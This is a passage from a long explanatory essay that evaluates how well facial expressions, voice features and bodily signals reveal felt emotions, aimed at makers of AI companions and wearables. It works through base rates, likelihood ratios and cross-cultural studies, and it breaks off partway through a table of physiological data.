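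The likelihood ratio explains why. It is the rate at which a signal appears with the emotion, divided by the rate at which it appears without it. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is a single multiplication:

odds of anger after the signal = likelihood ratio × odds of anger before it

A 5% chance of anger means odds of 1 to 19. The first scowl has a likelihood ratio of 23/5, or 4.6, which raises the odds to 4.6 to 19. A signal needs a ratio above 19 to make anger more likely than not. The rare scowl's ratio of 23 is high enough, while the detector's ratio of 18 falls just short. If a user scowls 23% of the time whatever their mood, the ratio is 1 and a scowl doesn't change the odds of anger.

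The same arithmetic limits other predictions of rare events. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) examines COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Its likelihood ratio for violent reoffending was 4.3, close to the first scowl's. Where 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently, 47% of those flagged as high risk did. By the paper's projection, that share would fall to 18% at a base rate of 5% and to 8% at a base rate of 2%.

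The review's grades also have a weakness, which is that they don't account for how common an emotion is. A facial configuration with 90% reliability and 90% specificity would reach the top of the "strong" band on both. But if people are angry 5% of the time, someone making that face would be angry only about a third of the time. With 70% on both, which also counts as strong, the figure is 11%. For a rare emotion, false alarms matter more than missed cases, though critics of emotion recognition tend to stress how seldom angry people scowl.

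The absence of a scowl is even less informative. Under the first set of assumptions, it lowers the chance of anger from 5% to about 4%, so a companion would have almost no evidence for treating a smooth brow as a sign of calm.

### How often people are angry

The assumed 5% is reasonable for anger of any strength. *The Role of Co-occurring Emotions and Personality Traits in Anger Expression* reports a study that asked people at random moments over two weeks how they felt, and they reported at least some anger on 6.19% of occasions. *Retrospective Ratings of Emotions* almost certainly describes the same data, with seven prompts a day and 10,667 answers in total.

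But most of that anger was mild. Of the 660 reports, 475 were of slight anger, 138 of moderate anger and 47 of strong anger, so people reported strong anger on about 0.4% of all occasions. The rate also depends on how researchers ask. In *Tracking everyday emotional experiences in university students*, students ticked any words on a list that applied to them, and "angry" appeared in 1.2% of entries, compared with 36% for "tired".

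The table gives the probability of anger after each of the three signals, at each of these base rates.

| How often the person is angry | Scowl, with stray scowls in 5% of other moments | Scowl, with stray scowls in 1% of other moments | Detector with 90% caught and 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2% (any anger) | 23% | 60% | 54% |
| 5% (assumed above) | 20% | 55% | 49% |
| 1.2% (students ticking "angry") | 5% | 22% | 18% |
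| 0.4% (strong anger) | 2% | 9% | 7% |

The bottom row should worry a maker most, because a companion's help would presumably matter most during strong anger. Strong anger may well show more clearly on the face than mild anger does, but even if a detector caught every moment of it, with false alarms in 5% of other moments, only 8% of its alarms would be correct. Some of the false alarms would at least be milder anger.

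A companion that monitors the user's face all day can raise many false alarms. If it checks once a minute for 16 waking hours, it makes 960 checks, and the user would be strongly angry at about four of them. The detector in the table would probably catch all four, but it would also raise about 48 false alarms. These would come in runs, since a user who frowns at a tax form may keep frowning for ten minutes. For the same reason, ten scowls in a row are much weaker evidence of anger than ten scowls at separate times. A program that multiplied the odds of anger by 4.6 for each scowl would soon put the probability close to 100%, even if the user wasn't angry.

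Laboratory tests can hide this. If half the clips in a test show angry people, the same detector is right about 95% of the time when it reports anger. That figure is high because anger is far more common in the test than at home, though the detector is no better at telling anger from other states.

Common emotions are easier to detect. *Emotions in Everyday Life* found that people reported joy 35% of the time and anxiety 29%. A joy detector with the same 90% and 5% rates would be right about nine times in ten when it reported joy. This is less impressive because a high base rate also makes guessing easier. In the two-week study, people reported at least some happiness on 68% of occasions, so a robot that always answered "happy" would have been right that often without a camera.

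The maker of an AI companion may do better to have it infer irritation rather than anger. People in that study reported irritation on 26% of occasions, and on 77% of the occasions when they felt angry. "You seem irritated" is therefore a safer guess than "You seem angry", though somebody would have to measure how often irritated people scowl.

Low base rates are a problem for watches that try to detect stress, as they are for cameras that try to detect anger. In *Real-life Psychological Experiences and Cardiac Autonomic Physiology*, a study of heart-attack survivors, women reported feeling stressed 8.6% of the times they were asked, and men 5.9%.

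### What a weak cue is good for

An engineer might object that this standard for scowls is too strict. In the first example, seeing a scowl raised the probability of anger from 5% to 20%, and doctors don't ignore evidence that strong but order another test, as they do after a positive mammogram.

The objection is correct, and it changes the question from whether the cue is informative to what a companion should do when the probability of anger is 20%. Acting on the cue is worthwhile if the benefit of being right, multiplied by the probability of anger, exceeds the harm of being wrong, multiplied by the probability of no anger. At 20%, the benefit has to be more than four times the harm.

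Even a weak inference can justify some responses, because a mistake would do little harm. A robot can wait a second longer before speaking, or hold back a joke, and little is lost if the user was only squinting. An open question such as "How was your day?" also carries little risk, and the answer is much better evidence than a scowl. Saying "You seem angry" is a worse choice because it states the likely error aloud. Recording "angry at 6.40 pm" in the user's profile is worse still, since later replies may rely on the record without allowing for the fact that it had only a one-in-five chance of being right. An automatic message to a relative or a carer would need a much higher probability that the inference was correct.

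The harm done by errors also depends on how often the robot checks. With a check every minute, the user in the first example would be scowling during about 57 checks a day but angry during only 11 of them. If the robot asked a kind question each time it detected a scowl, the questions would become unbearable and make the user angry more often.

A higher base rate makes the same scowl stronger grounds for inferring anger. If half of the people who have just read a message cancelling their holiday are angry, the same likelihood ratio of 4.6 gives an 82% probability that a scowling user in that position is angry, provided that scowls are no more common among the calm readers than among other calm people. Human observers seem to reason in roughly this way. *Affective Cognition* (2015) describes four experiments in which people judged how others felt during a simple gambling game, and a model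 based on Bayes' rule closely matched the way they combined several cues. Because the model was compared with the observers' judgements, the result shows that people combine evidence sensibly, but not how often they are right about the feeling.

Engineers can also build base rates into a system. *Emotion Entanglement and Bayesian Inference for Multi-Dimensional Emotion Understanding* (2026) tested language models on written scenes and found that some of them reported rare emotions too often. Adjusting their answers towards the real frequencies made those reports more precise. A companion with a similar correction would treat the lone scowl as a 20% chance of anger and, if it had to pick a label, would pick "not angry". It would hardly ever say that a user seemed angry based on a scowl alone.

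Weak cues can mislead a company even if it only wants to know how often its users are angry, not which ones. If users scowl in 5.9% of moments, the first set of assumptions implies that they are angry in 5%. But if they scowl in 4% of the moments when they aren't angry, instead of 5%, the same 5.9% implies that they are angry in 10% of moments. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate therefore doubles the estimate. Comparing the same users before and after a product change is safer, as long as the change doesn't give them a new reason to squint at the screen.

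## How closely facial movements follow reported feelings

The examples in the last section were based on the assumption that people scowl 23% of the times they are angry. Researchers estimate such figures by comparing people's faces with what they say they felt.

Researchers usually describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a numbered catalogue of facial muscle movements. Basic emotion theorists expect anger to bring a lowered brow (number 4) and tightened eyelids (7), among other movements. They expect happiness to bring raised cheeks (6) and raised lip corners (12), which together make a Duchenne smile. Coding faces by hand is slow. In *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026), one trained coder needed about 200 hours for 264 clips of two to five seconds each.

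### How often the expected face appears

*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) reports three meta-analyses of studies on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The first counted only full expressions measured with the Facial Action Coding System, and found that the predicted expression appeared in about 13% of episodes of the emotion on average. The second also included partial expressions and other coding methods, and the rate rose to 23%. The third found an average correlation of 0.30 between how intense people said the emotion was and how intense the predicted expression was. Disgust was the most closely linked to its predicted expression, and surprise the least.

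On the scale that Barrett and colleagues use, 0.13 is no support and 0.23 is weak support. The higher rate includes partial expressions, which are easier to misread. If a lowered brow alone counts as a partial scowl, someone squinting into the sun could be counted as partly scowling.

Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions "do not reliably co-occur with their predicted facial signal". Two years later, Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) responded in the same journal with a comment titled *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They argued that the meta-analyses had found a substantial link and that Durán and Fernández-Dols had misread it. The effects were as large as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects in personality and social psychology.

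The two sides can disagree this sharply about the same numbers because they mean different things by "reliably". Witkower and colleagues call a link reliable if it appears robustly across studies and is large by the standards of the field. Durán and Fernández-Dols mean that the signal is usually there when the emotion is. They could accept the whole comparison with social psychology and keep their conclusion, because an effect can be large for psychology even when most angry people don't scowl.

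At a correlation of 0.30, seeing a person's face only slightly improves a companion's guess about what that person feels. Suppose two people watch the same film clip and one of them shows the predicted expression more strongly. If both measures follow a bell curve, that person will also report the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Predicting each person's rating from their face, instead of guessing the average rating for everyone, reduces the typical error by about 5%. The comparison with social psychology doesn't make this any better, because the average effect in that field isn't a standard for products that tell people how they feel.

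Witkower and colleagues also reasonably objected that Durán and Fernández-Dols excluded studies that follow the same person through several episodes from their main analyses. Comparing different people can obscure the link between face and feeling, because some people have livelier faces than others, and one person may rate a feeling 6 out of 10 where another would rate it 8. A companion watches one user for months, so its situation is closer to that of the excluded studies, and the link there may well be stronger.

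They also objected that the main analysis of happiness excluded studies of amusement. People seem to smile most reliably when they are amused. Manokara and colleagues found smiles in 89% of the clips in which people relived something amusing. The figure for happiness therefore depends partly on whether amusement counts as happiness.

*Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 article on the need for spontaneous expressions in research, describes the link between facial movements and reported feelings as above chance but "weak and variable". It cites Witkower and colleagues in support, though they would presumably object to the word "weak".

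### Joy shows more than sadness

An average over six emotions hides large differences between them. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) had Korean adults watch film clips alone, told them to experience the emotions naturally, and used software to score their faces. Among the 148 people in the final analysis, the correlation between facial expression and reported feeling was 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety. For sadness it was 0.14, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample of that size. This was a fairly easy test, because the researchers scored expressions only as positive or negative rather than trying to identify the specific emotion.

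The sad clips made people sad, with a median rating of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. But the median score for negative expression was 0.18 during those clips and 0.17 during the neutral ones, which included footage of a shopping district. A companion that relied on the typical face in this experiment could not have told a very sad person from someone watching a neutral clip.

The same study shows how a single scale can be wrong for whole groups. Women smiled more than men at the joyful clips but didn't report significantly more joy, so software that reads happiness from smiles would rate the women as happier. The researchers also excluded seven participants with abnormally high face scores. When they checked by hand, they found that in some cases the software had scored eyebrow shape or makeup as sadness, and naturally large eyes as fear. A company can't easily exclude customers with such faces.

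*Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* (2025) reports an experiment in which people spoke over video in conditions designed to make them angry, joyful or sad. They reported feeling the intended emotions, but their measured facial anger and sadness did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Facial joy did differ, but only because it was lower in the sad condition. Angry speakers showed about as much facial joy as joyful ones, perhaps because people smile at whoever they are talking to.

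The best recent figures for face reading come from *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships*, a 2026 study of FaceReader, a commercial program that scores expressions. In one group of participants, the program's scores correlated with reported feelings at 0.87 for valence, 0.87 for happiness, 0.60 for anger and 0.55 for sadness. If such results held in ordinary homes, a maker would have a good case for claim 3 for valence. But in the study's other group the valence correlation was only 0.46 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.69), and the program's arousal scores did not significantly match reported arousal in either group. A maker who quotes the higher valence figure would need to show that its users resemble the first group.

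### What 45,231 reactions revealed

Sellers of face reading might object that most of this research looks for a handful of textbook expressions or uses small samples, and that machine learning could find subtler patterns in more data. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) tested this. Eleven of the 16 authors worked at Hume AI or Google Research, and Google Research paid for part of the work. If anything, the authors had a commercial reason to hope that faces would be informative, which makes their less favorable results easier to believe.

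Researchers collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos of things such as births, accidents, practical jokes and landscapes. After each video, viewers chose from 34 emotion words and rated the intensity of each choice. Most viewers answered in English, and 61 people in Japan answered in Japanese.

The on-screen instructions told viewers to use their faces expressively and "react in a way that would allow others to understand your feelings". The researchers added this because some people in a pilot had held back their expressions. The viewers were therefore partly communicating with an imagined audience, and Cowen and colleagues acknowledge that some may have made the face they thought the video called for. People using a companion robot get no such instruction, so their faces would probably reveal less.

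Each recording then received 102 scores. Human raters, who did not know which video was playing, judged which of 42 emotions the viewer felt, and a neural network trained on similar judgements supplied the rest. The researchers thus described each face by its perceived emotion, as in claim 2, and tested how well that predicted felt emotion. They used a linear model, which adds up the 102 scores with a different weight for each. They fitted it on all the videos but one, predicted the feelings that the remaining video evoked, and repeated this for every video.

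When the model used one recording per video, its predictions correlated at 0.26 with the average American viewer's reported experience, and at 0.14 in Japan. As the researchers averaged reactions over more viewers, the correlation approached 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. When they pooled all countries, it passed 0.9 for amusement, disgust, joy and surprise. Surprise had come last in the meta-analyses of Durán and Fernández-Dols, so people's surprised faces may differ greatly from one another and from the textbook expression, but still have something in common that appears in an average.

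### Why averaging works, and why a companion can't do it

The jump from 0.26 to 0.70 comes from cancelling out individual differences. One viewer laughs at a practical joke, another winces and a third has an itchy nose. Cowen and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in an average of N viewers reflects what viewers have in common:

r_N² = 1 / [1 + (1 − r₁²) / (N × r₁²)]

Here r₁² is the share of the relevant variation that one viewer's recording captures, which was 14.5% in the United States. For 14 viewers, (1 − 0.145) / (14 × 0.145) is 0.42, and 1 / 1.42 is 0.70. Recordings of 14 viewers capture about 70% of the variation, nearly five times as much as a recording of one. In Japan, one viewer's recording captured 3.1%, and it would take about 73 viewers to reach 70%.

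The formula also accounts for the low correlations. This kind of noise multiplies the best achievable correlation by the square root of the share captured. For one American viewer, that gives 0.70 × √0.145 = 0.27, almost exactly what the researchers found. The table extends the calculation to larger groups.

| Viewers averaged | Share captured, US | Expected correlation, US | Share captured, Japan | Expected correlation, Japan |
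|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 0.27 | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 46% | 0.47 | 14% | 0.30 |
| 14 | 70% | 0.59 | 31% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 89% | 0.66 | 62% | 0.63 |

A companion has only one user, so when that user reads a message cancelling their holiday, the system can't average their face with those of 13 other people reading the same message. It could average many frames of the user's face, which would remove the effect of a badly lit frame or a passing twitch. But this wouldn't remove the user's own habits, such as always narrowing their eyes when reading, because those appear in every frame.

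Averaging over viewers also measures how a video affects people in general, not how one user feels. A film studio or an advertiser might want to know the general effect, but a companion could learn it without a camera, from other viewers' ratings of the film its user is watching.

### People's own faces and their own reports

Cowen and colleagues got the correlation of 0.26 by comparing each face with other people's reports, so it doesn't measure how well a face reveals that person's own feelings. They separately compared people's faces with their own reports, but the paper gives that result only in relative terms. In that analysis, 70% of the variation in reports that expressions explained was particular to the individual. The face of someone from the same country, filmed while watching the same video, could have explained the other 30% equally well.

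People's own faces explained a little over three times as much about their feelings as a compatriot's face did. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to read individuals, because it means the expressions carried information about the person as well as the video. The amount of information was still small, though, since the 70% is a share of a small total. Cowen and colleagues write that the accuracy for individuals "remains difficult" to establish, because they could not estimate how consistently people report their own emotions. Someone who chooses from 34 words and a 100-point scale might well answer differently if asked again, and then even a perfect face reader would seem to make mistakes. Inconsistent reporting lowers the correlations in every study that relies on self-report, so the true links are probably somewhat stronger than the published ones.

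The study gives less support to products that name emotions. Viewers' reports varied along at least 21 distinct dimensions, and averaged facial expressions could distinguish 12. Fear merged with anxiety, joy with relief, and sadness with anger, so a robot that says "You seem angry" could be talking to someone who is sad. More data or better models might separate some of these pairs. But Cowen and colleagues say their findings don't support the idea that "facial movements are diagnostic of underlying emotional states".

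### Taking a model from one country to another

Companies often want to train a model in one country and sell it in another. Cowen and colleagues tested how well models transfer between the United States and Japan, using averaged reactions from each country. A model trained on Japanese faces predicted American experience with a correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.70 for a model trained in the United States. The American model's predictions had almost no correlation with Japanese experience (0.01), compared with 0.80 for the model trained in Japan.

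Most of the trouble came from differences in intensity. Expressions of amusement, disgust, joy and romance were more than 60% stronger in North America and Europe than in Japan, so a slight smile in Japan might mean as much as a broad grin in the United States. The researchers corrected for this by normalising each of the 102 scores within each country (subtracting the country's average and dividing by its standard deviation), so that a score describes how strong an expression is by local standards. After this step, the American model reached 0.67 in Japan, and the Japanese model reached 0.61 in the United States.

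This helps makers, because the normalising step needs only recordings of local faces, not reports of feelings. It is also evidence against a strong version of the view that facial movements mean different things in different cultures. But there were only 61 Japanese participants, the people who labelled the expressions worked in English, and the researchers adjusted the emotion ratings to allow for imperfect translation between the two languages. The most important limit for a companion is that the 0.67 is for averaged reactions. For a single Japanese recording, the figure was only 0.14 with a model trained in Japan.

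Estimating arousal instead of named emotions could also cause problems abroad. When English-speaking and Japanese viewers rated the same videos, their ratings of how pleasant the videos felt had a correlation of 0.74, but their arousal ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.065). A model that perfectly predicted English speakers' arousal ratings would therefore be no use for predicting those of Japanese viewers.

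*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of people ranging from infants to Olympic athletes. Consistent with the results above, it concluded that people in different cultures produce broadly similar expressions but differ in how often and how intensely they do so. This similarity doesn't show that faces match feelings, since people in two countries could have the same habit of smiling when they aren't happy.

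In one of the reviewed studies, Japanese and American students watched stressful videos. When a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles, while the Americans' expressions stayed the same. Normalising by country would not correct for this difference, because a model would need information about who else was present as well as the country.

### Smiles and company

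Field studies of winning athletes and bowlers suggest that the presence of other people matters in other settings too. For *Are smiles a sign of happiness?* (2014), Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols (Fernández-Dols later co-wrote the 2021 meta-analyses) filmed judo fighters in the seconds after a win, when they would be expected to be very happy. At a Spanish under-23 championship, 13 of the 55 winners smiled within seven seconds, and eight (15% of the winners) gave a Duchenne smile. Among fighters who won important international matches by an instant victory, 21% gave a Duchenne smile. All eight Duchenne smiles in the Spanish study came while the winner was facing the audience and gesturing to it.

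Matsumoto and Willingham (2006), in *The Thrill of Victory and the Agony of Defeat*, had found something very different at the Athens Olympics, where 29 of 40 fighters gave Duchenne smiles after winning a medal match. They argued that an athlete's first expression comes too early for the audience to influence it. Crivelli and colleagues object that the study used 190 of a professional photographer's 2,735 photographs, which is not a systematic sample, and that it didn't separate out moments when the athletes were interacting with others. Sports photographers presumably also prefer to photograph winners who are smiling.

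The Spanish study also has a weakness. The winners' most common facial actions were an open mouth and a lowered head, which is how exhausted people look, so the first seven seconds after a fight may be a poor time to look for smiles.

Exhaustion can't explain the results of the other studies that Crivelli and colleagues review. Bowlers who had just scored a strike smiled 78% of the time when they were interacting with someone and 9% of the time when they weren't. For football fans whose team had scored, the figures were 70% and 7%. Olympic gold medallists smiled for up to 76% of the time while receiving their medals and greeting the crowd, but for only 10% while waiting behind the podium and 3% during the national anthem. Those who answered questions about their feelings said they had been about equally happy throughout. Ekman could reasonably reply that a display rule forbids grinning during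 an anthem, but a display rule explains the bowlers' behaviour less well.

If people respond to a companion robot as they do to human company, a user will tend to smile while talking to it and stop when turning back to a book, however much they are enjoying the book. A robot that recorded smiles as happiness would then log the user as happiest when talking to it. This is a guess, since none of these studies involved a robot, but a maker could easily test it by asking users how they feel during both activities.

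### The same face with other feelings

There is less evidence on specificity, meaning how seldom a facial expression appears without the emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues, 2021) provides some, using photographs from two books by Howard Schatz. Schatz had given the actors detailed scenes to play, such as one in which a biker walks out of a bar just as a Porsche backs into his Harley. Barrett co-wrote the study.

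The researchers used 604 of the photographs. One group of people read the scenes without the pictures and rated how strongly each one evoked 13 emotions, and three experts coded the actors' faces with FACS. The actors scowled in about 30% of the angry scenes, and about half of all scowls were in scenes of some other emotion. Actors used the expected face more consistently for fear, happiness and surprise than for anger, but their consistency was still only in the "moderate" band.

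Actors don't have to feel angry to play an angry scene, so the study is about expressed emotion. Still, it is striking that professional actors trying to convey anger convincingly scowled hardly more often than the laboratory averages.

Half of the scowls came from scenes that were not angry, which Le Mau and colleagues call a "50% false positive rate". That term is misleading because this share depends on how common anger is, and Schatz wrote a lot of angry scenes, 128 of the 604. If only 5% of the scenes had been angry and the actors had scowled just as often in each kind of scene, about 84% of the scowls would have come from scenes of other emotions.

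The actors used the expected faces no more consistently in the 444 most intense scenes than in the full set. Across nine emotions, the average share of expected faces that appeared in the wrong scenes rose from 58% to 77%. The intense scenes tended to evoke several emotions at once, as intense moments in life often do.

Other participants judged the faces with or without the scenes. When they had both, their judgements correlated more closely with ratings of the scene alone (median 0.84) than with ratings of the face alone (median 0.66). The face had more influence than the scene only for anger, which suggests that people tend to read a scowl as anger whatever the person feels.

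Smiles are no better for identifying a particular pleasant emotion. Manokara and colleagues recorded 163 Dutch speakers describing times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. The speakers then picked the few seconds in which they had expressed each emotion most intensely. The program FaceReader scored 25 facial movements in these clips, but its scores for only ten agreed well enough with a trained coder's for the researchers to use them. Some of the disagreement may have been human error, since there was only one coder. Even so, a program that can't reliably detect a movement fails at claim 1, before it tries to infer any emotion.

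People smiled in 89% of the amusement clips, but the study's figures imply that they smiled in roughly three-quarters of all the clips, so a smile was only about 1.2 times as common in amusement as in the whole set. Five emotions, including admiration and awe, had no characteristic movement among the ten. Gratitude and relief had the same characteristic movements, raised eyebrows and a raised chin. Manokara and colleagues call the effects small, and say they would probably have been larger if the study had compared pleasant emotions with unpleasant ones. But a robot like UBTECH's, with its "more than 20 fine-grained emotional states", has to tell similar pleasant emotions apart.

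## How closely voice and bodily signals follow reported feelings

The 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues is about facial movements, so a maker could accept all of it and reply that its robot also listens to the user's voice, or that its watch measures the user's pulse. The review's reasoning still applies to these signals, because a raised pulse, like a scowl, is evidence of anger only if it is more common in anger than at other times. But the review's figures apply only to faces. People can control their faces more easily than their heartbeats, so a bodily signal might follow feelings more closely than a face does. The review's supplement, *Facial Expressions of Emotion*, has 16 parts, including one about heart rate, sweating and similar signals but none about the voice.

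### What a voice offers apart from its words

A user can say "Fine" in a low mutter or a bright, high voice, and the transcript will be the same. *Digital Phenotyping of Voice Biomarkers for Psychological States in College Students* (Li, Maddala and colleagues, 2026) defines measurements that capture the difference. Pitch is how high or low the voice is, and its variance is how much the pitch changes. Loudness is the physical volume of the recording. Tempo includes words per minute and how often the speaker starts again after a pause. One common measure of voice quality compares the regular vibration of the voice with the noise in it, so a clear voice scores higher than a raspy or breathy one.

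Much of the research on these features concerns emotions people express. *Good vibrations*, a review of how voices convey positive emotions, identified 26 studies that compared happy or joyful voices with neutral ones. People expressing happiness spoke more loudly and at a higher, more variable pitch. People can deliberately speak this way without feeling happy, so these studies can't settle what a voice reveals about felt emotion.

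### Training on listeners, testing on speakers

Models that recognise emotion in speech usually learn from listeners' labels, because speakers' own ratings are scarce. El-Tawil and colleagues tested whether such models can predict what speakers say they feel. They trained three models on MSP-Podcast, a collection of 151,654 segments of podcast speech with listeners' ratings of valence and arousal. WavLM uses audio, while the other two, including Longformer, use transcripts.

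The researchers then tested the models on two other collections, the only speech recordings they knew of with speakers' own ratings on these scales. MuSE contains 273 unscripted monologues of about two minutes each. The speakers rated their valence and arousal as soon as they finished. IEMOCAP contains acted conversations. The speakers later watched the recordings and rated themselves in 2,411 segments, which averaged about four seconds.

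The table gives the main results as concordance correlation coefficients (CCC), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Comparison | MuSE, arousal | MuSE, valence | IEMOCAP, arousal | IEMOCAP, valence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners' ratings with speakers' own | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Speech model with listeners | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Speech model with speakers | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
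| Longformer with listeners | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Longformer with speakers | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

On the MuSE dataset, the speech model's predictions of arousal, or how worked up a speaker was, matched listeners' ratings fairly well but hardly matched the speakers' own ratings. This is a problem for voice products because arousal is what the sound of a voice is supposed to convey best. Valence, or how pleasant a feeling is, depends more on the words.

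A better model would not have solved the problem, because the listeners' own arousal ratings had a CCC of −0.04 with the speakers' ratings. A model that copied the listeners perfectly would have scored the same. Speakers and listeners may well use the scale differently, but that alone can't make a CCC negative, so the two sets of ratings did not rise and fall together. Listeners rated short segments while speakers rated whole monologues, but this difference doesn't fully explain the disagreement. When El-Tawil and colleagues averaged the listeners' ratings over each monologue, agreement on arousal got worse (−0.18), although agreement on valence improved slightly (0.35).

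The models did better on valence, and on MuSE they did best when they used words. Longformer scored 0.32 against the speakers' own ratings, and a general-purpose language model with no extra training scored 0.34. Listeners agreed with the speakers about as closely. Models trained on listeners' labels therefore seem to predict how a speaker feels about as well as those labels allow.

### Why the acted recordings look better

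A company that tested its product only on IEMOCAP would get a much more flattering result, with a CCC of 0.53 for arousal against speakers' own ratings instead of 0.03. This is probably mostly because the speakers were acting, so they were trying to make an emotion obvious, and because they rated themselves after watching the recordings, which gave them the same evidence as the observers. Someone who hears their own raised voice in a recording may well conclude they were agitated, even if they wouldn't have said so at the time. El-Tawil and colleagues point to this difference in timing as the main reason self-reports agree with observers' labels so much better in IEMOCAP than in MuSE.

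A companion that says "You seem angry" is describing a present feeling, so the ratings in MuSE suit it better than retrospective ones. Retrospective ratings still have some value, since people sometimes recognise a feeling only afterwards.

The researchers also trained their models further on IEMOCAP's self-reports before testing them on MuSE. Longformer's valence score rose only from 0.32 to 0.34, and its arousal score reached 0.13, the highest of any model. The speech model's valence score fell from 0.26 to 0.04, apparently because it had learned how actors' voices relate to actors' ratings, which was little help in predicting the ratings of people who were simply talking.

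### When the subject matters to the speaker

The models estimated valence far better on recordings whose content seemed to matter more to the speaker. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model score each sample's personal importance to the speaker from 1 to 5, using cues such as whether the speaker described real or hypothetical events. For MuSE samples with a score of 5, the best model's valence estimates had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.8 with the speakers' ratings. The CCC was 0.49 at a score of 4 and close to zero at scores of 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP, it also fell, from 0.7 at the highest score to about 0.25 at the lowest.

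A CCC of 0.8 against speakers' own reports is impressive, and it is the best evidence in the study for claim 3, that a system detects felt valence or arousal. But the model that achieved it used only transcripts, not audio, so the result is evidence about words. The same model had also assigned the significance scores, and it may have given high scores to passages in which speakers made their feelings clear.

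The spread of the ratings could also have helped. If people feel both much better and much worse when they talk about important things, their ratings will cover more of the scale, and an equally accurate model will get a higher CCC. El-Tawil and colleagues checked whether significance merely reflected valence and found almost no correlation between the two in MuSE (0.01). That result doesn't rule out a wider spread, because very happy and very unhappy monologues would cancel each other out in the correlation.

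If the result holds up, a companion could limit its estimates of a user's feelings to conversations about things that matter to the user, since these models did little better than chance during small talk.

What people feel also differs from what others perceive in their words. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), participants in customer-service conversations labelled the emotions in their own messages, and three annotators labelled the same messages. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, averaged 0.21 between the participants and the annotators. Annotators sometimes mistook annoyance for a neutral mood, a serious mistake in customer service.

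### Learning from the speakers instead

Models trained on listeners' labels are at a disadvantage in predicting felt emotion. *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life* (Koch, Harari and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training models on self-reports. Students rated their contentment, sadness and energy on their phones up to three times a day, then recorded a short description of their situation, thoughts and feelings. The researchers analysed 12,285 recordings from 934 people and tested each model only on people whose recordings had not been used to train it.

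The models' estimates had a median rank correlation of 0.37 with reported contentment, 0.35 with energy and 0.24 with sadness. These links are real but modest, similar to the average of 0.30 for faces. Most of the information came from the words. Transcripts alone gave 0.36 for contentment, while 88 standard measurements of pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality gave 0.15. For sadness, the model that used only those measurements predicted almost the same value for everyone, so the researchers couldn't calculate a correlation. They suggest that differences between phones, microphones and recording distances may have obscured information in the voices. A companion robot with one good microphone might avoid some of this problem.

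The 0.35 for energy is hard to compare with the near-zero arousal scores on MuSE because the two studies measured different things. Koch and colleagues avoided the word "aroused" and asked students about their energy level, and the answers correlated with contentment (0.44). "Energy" may therefore have meant feeling lively and well rather than worked up. Words such as "tired" and "sick" also helped the model predict low energy. The acoustic measurements alone reached only 0.11, so the study provides little evidence that the sound of a voice reveals felt arousal.

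The students were also answering a question about how they felt, so they had reason to talk about their feelings, unlike a user discussing dinner. Masking explicit emotion words such as "happy" lowered the correlations for the transcript models by only 0.02 to 0.04, so the models weren't relying only on those words. Koch and colleagues left out recordings with fewer than ten words or less than five seconds of speech, which would have excluded the curt "Fine" from the user who came home scowling.

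A companion needs to detect when a user feels worse than usual, which is different from detecting that some people are generally more content than others. Koch and colleagues did not test how well their models track changes within one person. Li and colleagues studied such changes in 289 students, who answered voice prompts about three times a week for over two months and chose emojis to show how they felt. On days when students reported more negative feelings, they tended to speak more quietly and at a lower pitch than usual.

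These links were statistically clear but weak. The odds of a more negative report were 20% lower when a student's pitch was one standard deviation above its usual level, and 25% higher when it was one standard deviation below. For a student who normally reports a negative mood on 30% of days, a voice that much lower than usual would raise the probability to about 35%. The emojis for negative feelings included angry, anxious, sad and tired, so a low, quiet voice might mean only that the student was tired. The study also matched recordings and emojis by calendar day, although moods can change considerably within a day. One of the institutions behind the research was Pandora Bio, the company whose app the students used.

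### What happens in the body

Watches and similar devices measure effects of the autonomic nervous system, such as a faster heartbeat or more sweat. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, so a small sensor can detect slight changes. A basic emotion theorist might expect each emotion to produce its own pattern of these signals, called a fingerprint. Barrett's theory predicts that the patterns will vary with what the person is about to do.

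The largest test of these predictions is *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), a meta-analysis of 202 studies. In these studies, researchers induced emotions in the laboratory, for example with films or imagined scenes, and measured how people's bodies changed. The table gives some of the average changes from baseline, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Anger | Fear | Sadness | Happiness |
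|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Brief rises in skin conductance | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

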